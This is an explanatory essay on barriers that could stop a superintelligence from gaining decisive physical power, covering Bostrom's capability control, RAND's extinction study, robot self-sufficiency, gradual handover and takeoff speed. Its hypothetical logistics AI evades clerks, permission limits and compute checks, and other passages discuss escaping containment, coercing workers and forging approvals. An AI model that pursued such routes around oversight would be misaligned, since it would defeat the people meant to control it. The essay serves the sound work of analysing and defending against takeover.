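# Keeping a superintelligence from gaining decisive physical power over the world

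## What does it mean to keep decisive power from an AI?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from science and engineering to persuasion and strategy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. A superintelligence with aims its makers did not intend could be disastrous, and there are broadly two ways to lower the risk. Developers can try to give the AI better aims. People can also limit what an AI with bad aims could do, by sealing it off, keeping weapons, laboratories, machines and money away from it, restricting its computing power,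 and making the world as a whole harder to seize.

No superintelligence exists yet, so nobody has tested any of these barriers against one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which the evaluation nonprofit METR published in November, found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR rates each task by how long it takes people, and on its original chart the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models do worse at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

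### Takeover and decisive power

A takeover happens when an AI seizes decisive power against human wishes, whether or not people survive. In the best-known case for taking this possibility seriously, the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. An AI whose only goal was to solve one mathematical problem might have reason to turn the whole planet into computing hardware. Most accounts of takeover start with what researchers call a rogue AI, a system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend.

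Decisive physical power means enough control of weapons, industry, energy and machines that no human coalition could stop or reverse what its holder does. An AI that empties a bank, blacks out a city or even starts a war does terrible harm but may not meet this standard, because people who organise against it may still defeat it.

Bostrom's term is decisive strategic advantage, which means a lead in technology and resources large enough to permit complete world domination. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the size of the lead required depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler might have to withstand every existing and future attack, while a destroyer only has to succeed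 once.

Strategic advantage and physical power overlap, but they are different. A strategic advantage is a lead over others, so its size depends on how far behind they are. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this point about states, arguing that a very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over competitors who have today's systems, but none over competitors who are only slightly behind. Physical power is actual control over things like factories, power stations and weapons. An agent could have a strategic advantage for some time before it gained that control, and it might conceivably never gain it.

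Readers of Bostrom debated roughly this gap in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. One proposed the early American monopoly on atomic bombs as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, arguing that with a few bombs and a quick supply of more, the United States could have attacked Soviet cities and dominated the world. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few cities might have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. Both agreed that the United States had the better weapon, but they disagreed about whether it could have used that weapon to control the world. In the group's other example, the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, a few hundred Spaniards brought the ships and steel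 that gave them a technological lead, while local rebels who joined them supplied much of the manpower.

Writers on AI and international politics now have the same dispute about nuclear weapons. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), believers in a decisive advantage expect advanced AI to yield new weapons and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and then to let the leader hold its position indefinitely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it far from clear that this is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory strike below a disastrous level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Most of this literature is about a state gaining this advantage, but Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escaped control might gain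 it instead.

A superintelligence would, by definition, think better than humans. It might or might not be able to use that advantage to gain control of the physical world, and the barriers all apply to the steps it would have to take to do so.

### Limiting what an AI can do, and shaping what it wants

Bostrom described the task as a new version of an old problem, in which an employer wants an employee to carry out the employer's wishes but the employee may have other ideas. An AI developer faces the same problem, with the added difficulty that watching the AI's behaviour is not enough, because a system with bad aims would have reason to behave well while it was weak. Grace's notes on the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 13*, give Bostrom's two remaining answers. Capability control means limiting what an AI can do. Motivation control, which Bostrom called motivation selection, means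 shaping what the AI wants, and it is the main aim of alignment research. The two can be combined, as when a bank hires honest cashiers and also locks the vault.

Bostrom listed four methods of capability control. One is boxing, which other writers call containment. It confines an AI to a system with a few guarded connections to the outside. For example, the AI might run on a computer in a locked room with no network cable, and its answers might appear as text on a single screen. But an AI must interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate.

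Incentive methods give the AI reasons to cooperate. The AI might receive a digital token for every task its overseers approve, with cryptography to stop it from awarding tokens to itself. If tokens lost value quickly over time, a scheme with a distant payoff would not be worth the risk of getting caught today. This method fits a little awkwardly with the others, because the EA Forum's *Capability control method* defines the whole family as restricting what an AI can do, which a reward doesn't do. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates efforts to block an AI's routes to power from efforts to make good behaviour more attractive.

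Stunting makes the AI itself less capable. For example, developers could withhold all information about computer networks and the people who run the system from an AI that designs medicines. However, a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information. Developers also have to make the system too weak to be dangerous but strong enough to be useful, and it is not obvious that this is always possible.

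A tripwire is a hidden test that leads to a shutdown if the AI fails it. For example, the operators might leave what looks like a list of administrator passwords where the AI can find it, and switch the AI off as soon as it tries to use one.

Bostrom thought these measures were worth taking but would not be enough. According to Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he said limits could be useful in the initial stages of building such a machine, but nobody could expect to keep the genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time". A superintelligence might, for instance, trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out. He therefore treated capability control as a supplement that protects people while they work on the AI's motives. In his summary of the argument for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher explains that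 Bostrom wanted either kind of control in place before an AI reaches superintelligence, because afterwards the AI could already hold a decisive strategic advantage.

Two further reasons for treating these methods as a supplement apply even if the AI never escapes. The first, from Carlsmith, is almost a matter of definition, since a superintelligence is vastly better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and an AI stunted enough to change that is no longer one. The second, from Grace, is that a boxed or stunted AI leaves its owner with a weaker tool, and sooner or later some less careful developer builds one without the limits. On this view, capability control is like slowing down AI research, in that it helps in the short term but solves nothing by itself. Grace also allows that this might be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could be nearly as useful as a free one, or could at least help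 people reach a safer position.

Some readers thought Bostrom had given up on simple methods too quickly. Grace quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who wanted more thought about ways to cut the AI's power by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. This is a good objection if the AI runs in one known building, but a much weaker one once copies run in many places.

### Where a barrier can stand

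Carlsmith's account of barriers is more general than Bostrom's list. He observes that an AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment, and he divides the environment into the immediate surroundings in which developers or users run the AI and the rest of the world. Better security inside an AI company changes the immediate surroundings, while an agreement between governments on how to respond to an escaped AI changes the wider world. Either change can remove some of the AI's options without reducing its capabilities.

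A barrier can have some effect even if an AI could still get past it. In Carlsmith's account, an AI goes rogue when it judges its best rogue option to be better than its best alternative, so lowering the odds of success can change its choice. This only works on an AI that has something to lose by failing. Carlsmith also expects barriers to work much better on AIs short of superintelligence than on a superintelligence, which might find strategies that no human could foresee or recognise.

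This division suggests four places for a barrier, two of them in the AI's immediate surroundings. The first is the boundary around the AI itself, where containment operates. The second is around what researchers call affordances, the resources or opportunities in an AI's surroundings through which it can affect the world, such as internet access, a bank account or a robot arm. A permission authorizes the AI to use an affordance in a stated way, for example to spend from the account up to a daily limit.

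The third place is computing power, or compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI systems. Compute affects an AI's capabilities as well as its surroundings, because it helps determine how able the AI becomes, and then how fast it works and how many copies of it can run. It also appeals to governments in a way that software doesn't, because chips are physical objects with a supply chain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how several scholars want to govern that supply chain much as states govern the material for nuclear bombs.

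The fourth is the wider world, where the work is called hardening. This means making infrastructure, institutions and people more resistant to attack or misuse, for example through better cybersecurity or better protection against engineered diseases. Any of the four may have chokepoints, which are steps that an action must pass through and where people or institutions can stop it.

### A logistics AI meets the four barriers

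Suppose a company that moves goods between ports, warehouses and shops has a very capable AI run its business. The AI plans routes, orders stock, books lorries and pays carriers. Suppose also that the AI wants far more control over the world than its owners would agree to.

At first the AI runs on a few isolated servers and can only send out delivery plans, which a clerk reads before they go out. This is containment, and while it lasts the AI can reach very little. But the AI also cannot respond when a ship arrives late at three in the morning. The company will want to widen the channel, especially if a competitor already has. Perhaps the company removes the restrictions for ordinary business reasons, or perhaps the AI finds a way out that nobody foresaw. Either way, it can now send messages to anyone.

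A logistics AI with narrow permissions cannot do very much. It is allowed to pay approved carriers up to a fixed sum each day and to order goods from a list. It is not allowed to open a bank account, hire staff, buy a chemical plant or drive a vehicle, and each of those steps requires someone else to agree: a bank officer, a manager, a licensing authority or a driver. But the AI's normal job is to move real goods, so a long run of orders, each within its permissions, could add up to something the owners would never have approved as a whole. A clerk who checks orders one at a time might not notice.

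If the AI got money and equipment this way, it would probably try to get more compute, to run thousands of copies of itself or train a better successor. The company's servers have a limited number of chips, so the AI would have to go to an outside data-centre operator for more. The operator can ask who the new customer is, notice an odd workload, refuse to sell, or cut the power. How well this works depends on whether every operator checks its customers and their workloads, since the AI needs only one that does not.

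An AI with funds, copies and perhaps some human helpers would still face power grids with well-defended software, laboratories that check who is ordering dangerous material, armies whose weapons need human operators, and governments that share information when something strange happens. It might do great damage at this stage, but it would fall short of decisive physical power without self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to maintain and expand their own power supply, chips and machines without human labour. The logistics AI may direct ten thousand lorries, but it depends on drivers, mechanics and power-station crews to keep the lorries and itself running. Those people could stop work if they understood in time what they were working for.

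## What would an AI need before it could overpower humanity?

The logistics AI directed ten thousand lorries but still depended on the people who drove and repaired them. Another AI might lack weapons, human helpers, or a place to run where nobody could switch it off. People might be able to withhold any of the things an AI needs for a takeover.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists six conditions for an AI acting on its own to cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The conditions are, roughly, capability (the AI can do dangerous things), autonomy (it can act without asking), access (it can reach systems that matter), persistence (it keeps running when people try to stop it), strategic competence (it plans well against opponents) and weak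 safeguards (people defend themselves badly). Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that each step towards disaster needs its own evidence. Proving hard theorems, for example, demonstrates one kind of capability but is very little evidence that an AI has access to power stations. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that route, though other routes may stay open.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

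RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy during the cold war, tried to work out what an AI would need to cause human extinction. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and Vermeer described the project in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. A single convincing scenario would have refuted it. The team counted only the death of every human, not the collapse of society, and asked whether an AI could cause this, leaving aside whether it would want to.

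They looked at three threats. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the team concluded that even if an AI launched all of them, some people would most likely survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, the smoke would block less sunlight than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The team worried more about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore need a pathogen that killed nearly everyone it infected, which the team thought was probably achievable. The AI would also have to infect the communities that would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, which the team saw as the main obstacle.

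Ordinary climate change would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. An AI would have to get these gases made without international monitors stopping it.

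So the hypothesis did not survive very well. The team regarded two of the three threats as possible routes to extinction, although Vermeer stresses that each would be immensely difficult and that none could happen by accident. They also identified four things an AI would need in every case:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
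- the ability to persuade humans to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without humans, because the work would have to continue after society began to collapse

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but thought somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Vermeer nevertheless opposes halting AI development, and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the dangerous gases, better monitoring for pandemics and investment in AI safety research. All but the last would harden the world, and would be useful even if no AI ever tried to overpower humanity.

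### Why takeover may need less than extinction

Critics who work on existential risk replied that RAND had studied the wrong event, because people who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. Their example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. They also argued that an AI that had gained control and wanted people gone could take as long as it liked and use any method. And they doubted that three researchers could list the options of something much more intelligent than they were, since a superintelligence would not have to choose from nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

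RAND's conclusion was about extinction, and the reply doesn't show that killing everyone directly is easier than the team thought. It does show that the study gives little reassurance about takeover, which could happen with nearly everyone alive. It also weakens RAND's estimate of extinction, because the obstacles the team found are mostly things people do, such as isolating themselves from a disease or watching for illegal gases and acting on what they find. An AI already in control could forbid isolation and dismiss the monitors. Extinction could therefore be much more likely after a takeover than in a world that is still fighting back.

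But the reply's phrase "once in control" leaves out the hard part, which is how the AI gained control. Rotterdam is also a weaker example than it looks, because the German army was already inside the country and had threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch therefore had good reason to expect more bombing if they resisted. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, or enough people willing to act as one. Much of the Dutch civil service also stayed at work during the occupation. Even then, Germany never had decisive physical power, since a coalition of outside armies defeated it in 1945 and it lost the country.

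RAND's four requirements look different if the aim is to rule people rather than kill them:

| Requirement | To kill everyone | To hold power over living people |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Extinction | Control, perhaps only as a means to some other goal |
| Physical systems | Enough to reach every isolated community | Enough to defeat or deter any coalition that resists |
| Human help | Needed until machines can finish the work | Needed for as long as people run the machines |
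| Working without humans | Necessary | Unnecessary at first, but power is insecure without it |

The motive is easier to acquire because, as Bostrom argued, an AI with almost any goal has some reason to want control. An AI may need fewer physical systems if a government gives in to its threats, since it then doesn't have to carry them out, but it may need more to stay in power, because it has to keep winning against people who are still alive and angry.

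### Self-sufficiency, and what people still do

An AI runs on chips that need constant electricity, and the supply of both depends on human labour at nearly every stage. Power stations need operators and repair crews, and many also need regular fuel deliveries. People also repair power lines after storms. A solar farm with batteries needs far fewer staff, so an AI that wanted independence would probably prefer one, but the panels and batteries eventually wear out and someone has to make new ones.

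Making new chips is much harder. The most advanced factories print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the best of these from parts supplied by thousands of other firms. The factories also need extremely pure chemicals, and engineers who can work out why a production line has started making faulty chips. They also depend on mines and refineries. Some mining companies already use driverless lorries, but people repair them. Repair may be the last of these jobs to be automated, because faults vary so much, from a seized bolt behind a pipe to a cable chewed by a rat.

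An AI could survive for a while on what already exists. With spare parts and its own solar farm, a data centre might run for months or even years with nobody inside. But the AI would get weaker as chips failed. If a fifth of the working chips failed every year, about half would be left after three years.

A robot workforce can grow only if each robot can do more work before it wears out than it takes to build another. Suppose a robot lasts five years. If building a new one takes two years of robot work, counting everything from digging up the ore to making the chips, each robot can produce two and a half successors and the population grows. If it takes six years, the population shrinks. This calculation assumes that robots can do every job involved. If they could do 99 percent of the jobs and only people could do the rest, the whole chain would stop when those people stopped working, however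 few of them there were.

An AI that depends on people for its electricity has a strong reason not to destroy humanity. This protection is limited, because the AI needs electricians, and farmers to feed them, but could do without a great many other people. It also doesn't need anyone's consent. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, and still kept them enslaved. An AI that controlled a region's water or electricity could threaten to cut it off, reward people who cooperated, and tell each worker as little as possible about what the others were doing.

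Coercion of this kind would be difficult to maintain. Skilled repair is hard to supervise, and a technician can usually make a machine fail on purpose. Carrying out some threats would also hurt the AI, because it uses the same power grid as everyone else. Its best option might be to force people to build the robots that would replace them. Until those robots worked, the AI would be vulnerable, and every month of delay would give its opponents another chance to stop it. An AI that still needed human workers might therefore have to hurry quite a lot, so the claim that an AI in control has no need to hurry applies best to one that no longer needs them.

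### What robots can do now

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced it as the company's most capable model of this type. Its best-known result comes from active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the right containers, succeeding 96 percent of the time. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

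The result is impressive, but it is hard to judge how much so because Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each one took or how fast the line was moving. Reliability also matters more as jobs get longer. A robot that got each step of a twenty-step job right 96 percent of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, would finish the whole job about 44 percent of the time. Real robots can often try again after a mistake such as dropping a bracket, so the true figure might be much higher, but trying again would not repair a cracked lens in a chip factory.

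Results on other tasks vary widely. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts, up from zero for the earlier model. It took down a hanging mug and put it on a table 75 percent of the time, up from 29, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52 percent of the time, up from zero.

General-purpose language models can now control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of such models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could carry over only the notes and code it wrote. The testers then scored it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its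 100 attempts, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Real machines are slower and more expensive to run this way. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on one set of real-robot tests, the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model use, or $230 an hour, excluding the cost of the robot. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* explains that this is partly because the models think slowly between commands and the internet connection adds a delay. It suggests that engineers can probably overcome both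 problems.

Another obstacle for an AI is misunderstanding its physical surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written versions. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand what was around them, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a home. The results do suggest that a model can choose the right action in a written scenario and still get it wrong when controlling a robot. An AI trying to run a power station could have the same trouble.

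None of the ten tasks in the Artificial Analysis test was a repair. A score for pouring coffee can't show whether a robot would last a year in a dusty mine, or whether a thousand robots could keep one another working without a human engineer. The robots' successes also involve human labour that is easy to overlook. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer explained that a robot typically learns a task after a person has guided it through the motions hundreds of times.

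### When could AI do without human labour?

Progress is fast enough that these limits may not last. Playground measures the odds that the leading system will outscore an older robot model on the same test. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. The firm calculates that if the recent pace held for another year, the leading system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at around three minutes and $12 each. At the older pace, it would finish about a quarter. The faster trend is based on only three months of data, and much of the rise came from two models that appeared within eight days of each other.

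Robot forecasts have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected decades of them, including a Wall Street analyst's 1983 claim that the real market for personal robots was ten years away and a South Korean minister's 2005 prediction that every South Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Some recent forecasts have been too pessimistic. The designer of the humanoid test expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but robots did both using only cameras.

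Some forecasts are about intelligence instead. A researcher on the gradual loss of human power, writing for Imagining the Digital Future, expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless people change course. Neither kind of forecast gives a date for when AI would be self-sufficient. Even if a robot could do any job, AI would need a very large number of them, plus factories to make replacements, and those take time to build. People also disagree about how much a superintelligence could shorten that time.

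People may build many of the robots anyway, for ordinary commercial reasons, and an AI that could take them over would not have to build them itself. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that a software update might one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. It also expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and thinks that existing good practice for networked machines could reduce the danger if companies followed it.

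### Seizing power and being handed it

This section has so far assumed that the AI must take what it needs from unwilling people. People could also hand power to AI systems because they find them useful and keep giving them more to do. The contributor to Imagining the Digital Future thinks that humanity could lose power either way, quickly through a rogue AI or gradually, and could go extinct as a result. The contributor thinks this outcome is not guaranteed but "could be more likely than not". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones, which include enfeeblement and the concentration of power.

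In the gradual case, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which AI systems first receive authority over important decisions, human influence then erodes, and people finally lose any realistic way to regain it. They say that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People keep their power if they can still overrule the AI, replace it or change the rules. Modern societies already depend heavily on electricity without being ruled by the grid. An AI might be different because it could make the decisions as well as carry them out.

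Suppose the logistics company gives its AI control of purchasing one year, hiring the next and contract negotiations the year after. Each change saves money. The dispatchers who used to plan routes by hand retire, and the company doesn't replace them. In the second year, the company could have switched the AI off and got through a bad month. Ten years later, if its competitors have made the same changes, switching the AIs off might leave the shops empty within days, and a manager with the legal right to do it may be too afraid of the shortages to act.

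Sienicki and Sienicki express the underlying worry as a gap between two quantities,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where the first term stands for what AI systems can bring about at time t and the second for people's ability to understand, restrain and interrupt them. Neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap, and the paper offers it only as shorthand. A widening gap need not be dangerous if people had plenty of control to spare. In the logistics company both terms move the wrong way, since each new permission raises the first and each retirement lowers the second.

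Seizure and handover call for different defences. To seize power, an AI has to get past barriers, and this involves acts that people would want to stop if they noticed them, such as theft, threats or an escape. In a handover, people remove the barriers themselves, openly and often for good reasons. There may be no crime to detect, and the AI need not have bad aims. But a handover takes years, and people can stop it at any point while they still have a practical alternative. Keeping that alternative means paying every year for trained staff and a way to run things by hand, which a company under pressure from competitors may decide it can't afford.

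The two can also happen in sequence. An AI that already runs the warehouses, pays the staff and directs the robots has most of the things on RAND's list that it would otherwise have to gain. If such a system had bad aims, or acquired them in a later update, much of the takeover would be complete before it did anything its owners had forbidden.

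## How fast could intelligence be turned into physical power?

An AI that already ran warehouses and payroll would have a head start on a takeover. One that began with a few servers would have to learn more, get machines and materials, and build whatever was missing. People would have many chances to notice and stop it if that took years, but a barrier that only caused delay might help very little if it took days.

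Researchers have argued for decades about the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. They often conflate how quickly AI can become more intelligent, which may depend mostly on software, with how quickly a very intelligent AI could then get things done in the physical world. These two speeds could be very different. A jump in intelligence within a week would leave people little time to prepare, but it would not by itself give the AI factories.

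### The case for a fast takeoff

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that a machine more intelligent than any human could design better machines than humans can, that those machines could design still better ones, and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Bostrom later defined a fast takeoff as one that occurs over a short interval, "such as minutes, hours, or days". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that after a critical point "self-improvement reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less".

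Intelligence usually becomes physical power through new technology. Bostrom's example was molecular nanotechnology, or manufacturing by molecule-sized machines, which he thought would be useful for almost any goal a superintelligence might have. If each machine could build a copy of itself in a day, one machine would become more than a thousand in ten days and about a billion in thirty. An AI with such machines might not have to wait for mines, chip factories and robot repair crews. Nobody has built such a machine, but living cells are made of molecular machinery and copy themselves, so the general idea breaks no law of physics.

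In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, quotes all three writers and disagrees with them. Luuk accepts that a superintelligence could exploit flaws in existing systems, but argues that inventing new physical technology requires experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

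### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk splits an AI's competence, its ability to get results in the world, into three ingredients. Intelligence has a narrow meaning here: if two systems have the same knowledge and the same computing budget, the more intelligent one proposes hypotheses that more often pass their tests. Knowledge is the set of tested facts that the AI can consult without running new experiments or breaking into anything. Control is the set of actions the AI can actually carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. With each ingredient scored from 0 to 1,

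competence = IKC + KC + C.

The first term covers discovering something new and acting on it. KC covers following a known recipe, which takes much less intelligence. C alone covers cases where power is enough without much understanding, as when a leader of ordinary ability inherits an autocratic state and uses it to do enormous harm.

Suppose an AI has perfect intelligence, half the relevant knowledge and very little control, so that I = 1, K = 0.5 and C = 0.1. Its competence is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2. Halving its intelligence lowers this only to 0.175, while halving its control lowers it to 0.1. The formula guarantees that halving control halves competence, whatever the facts about AI turn out to be, because the sum equals C(1 + K + IK). The result is therefore not a strong argument for restricting control. Luuk presents the sum as an accounting device, not a measured law, and it is best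 read that way. The sum also describes a single moment, while the main worry about superintelligence is that a highly intelligent AI would use its intelligence to gain knowledge and control.

The argument that intelligence can't easily make up for missing knowledge is stronger. Luuk's example is Archimedes, who was probably as gifted as Einstein but could not have produced the theory of relativity, because he lacked algebra, centuries of planetary observations and the experiments on light that prompted it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. In drug discovery, chemists have about 10³³ molecules to choose from, and each serious candidate takes days or weeks to make, weeks or months to test for toxicity, and then years to put through trials.

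The covid vaccines are a good test of this because they were developed in a hurry. Moderna settled on its design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first members of the public got the vaccine in December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly the whole year. But much of that time was spent showing that the vaccine was safe for healthy people, which an AI developing a weapon would have no reason to do. It would still need to know that the weapon worked, and testing it on people might reveal the plan.

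### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Luuk also sets out a chain of conditions, because adding up scores doesn't show the order of events. In this chain, "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" means months to years.

- T1: A superintelligent AI exists.
- T2: The AI either has all the knowledge it needs at the start or lacks some of it.
- T3: If it lacks some, it acquires the rest, quickly or slowly.
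- T4: It turns that knowledge into enough control to cause a catastrophe, quickly or slowly.
- T5: Enough knowledge and enough control together make it competent to cause the catastrophe.
- T6: It misuses that competence quickly, misuses it eventually, or never does. This is the alignment problem.

If the fast version of every link in the chain holds, a fast catastrophe follows. The chain helps people who disagree about takeoff find which link they disagree about. It is less useful for estimating a probability because the links are not independent. An AI clever enough to acquire knowledge unusually quickly would probably also be unusually good at gaining control.

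Luuk's argument about experiments applies to T3, and only where the missing knowledge is physical. It has little force if the AI already knows everything it needs. Two of the three extinction routes that RAND examined used existing nuclear warheads or gases that industry already knows how to make. An AI taking such a route would have to gain control of equipment, which is T4, but experiments would not delay it. Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence could work out a great deal from very little evidence, or by reasoning alone. Luuk replies that such reasoning becomes knowledge only once somebody has tested it, and that if Bostrom is right, the difficulty moves from T3 to T4 and control matters even more.

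### Simulating a cleverer experimenter

To study how much faster a more intelligent experimenter would be, Luuk simulated agents that look for improvements by trial and error. Each agent has a pool of hypotheses, only a few of which are useful. It picks one, spends resources testing it, and keeps it if it helps. Some hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others.

An agent's intelligence is a number b between 0 and 1. With probability b, the agent picks the best useful hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and if r is the share of the pool that is useful, a random pick succeeds with probability r. The overall chance of a useful pick is therefore b + (1 − b)r. If b₁ is the intelligence of the cleverer agent and b₂ that of the other, the cleverer agent's advantage is

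M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r].

If every test takes equally long, the cleverer agent can expect its next success M times sooner than the other agent. Luuk sets b₁ at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and b₂ at 0.1 for a regular one. If one hypothesis in twenty is useful, r = 0.05 and M = 0.905 / 0.145, or about 6.2. On average, the superintelligent agent then needs about 1.1 tests per success and the regular one about 6.9. As useful hypotheses become rarer, r approaches 0 and M approaches b₁/b₂, which is 9. If every hypothesis were useful, both agents would do equally well and M would be 1.

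The simulation has six scenarios and five levels of intelligence, with 100 runs of each combination. Agents start with 70 percent of the knowledge in the two easiest scenarios and 10 percent in the others. A physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. Two scenarios add authorization delays at ten steps that many later steps depend on. Each of those ten steps takes 20 times as long in the digital case and 5 times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time an agent took to find every improvement it could, counted in digital tests.

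| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no added duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge available, many duds | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital, no delays | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no delays | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

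Luuk sees a dilemma for believers in a fast takeoff. Intelligence hardly helps with easy problems, because even a poor guesser soon succeeds. It helps a lot with hard problems, but mostly because the regular agent wastes so much time, and the superintelligent agent still has to wait for its own tests. If each physical test took a month, the superintelligent agent would need about ten months without authorization delays and eighteen with them, while the regular agent would need more than seven years even without delays. Ten months would be alarmingly fast for a new technology, but still much slower than the minutes, hours or days of Bostrom's fast takeoff.

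In the digital case, authorization delays cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the regular agent from 8.6 to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that such delays slow down intelligent agents disproportionately. That's true as a proportion, but the delays added 41 units of time for the superintelligent agent and 56 for the regular one. Even with delays, the superintelligent agent finished well before the regular agent did without them. Anyone relying on delays as a barrier needs to know how much they slow the AI itself. They made it take about five times as long in the digital case and a little under twice as long in the physical one.

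The digital figure may also be too low. In the simulation, a delay lasts as long as twenty tests, so if an AI could run a test every minute, an approval would take twenty minutes. Real approvals depend on office hours and on somebody reading the request. If each took a working day, two or three of them would take up nearly all of either agent's time, and the difference in intelligence would have almost no effect on how quickly they finished. An AI that could forge an approval or find a way around it would avoid the wait, but no agent in the simulation can do either.

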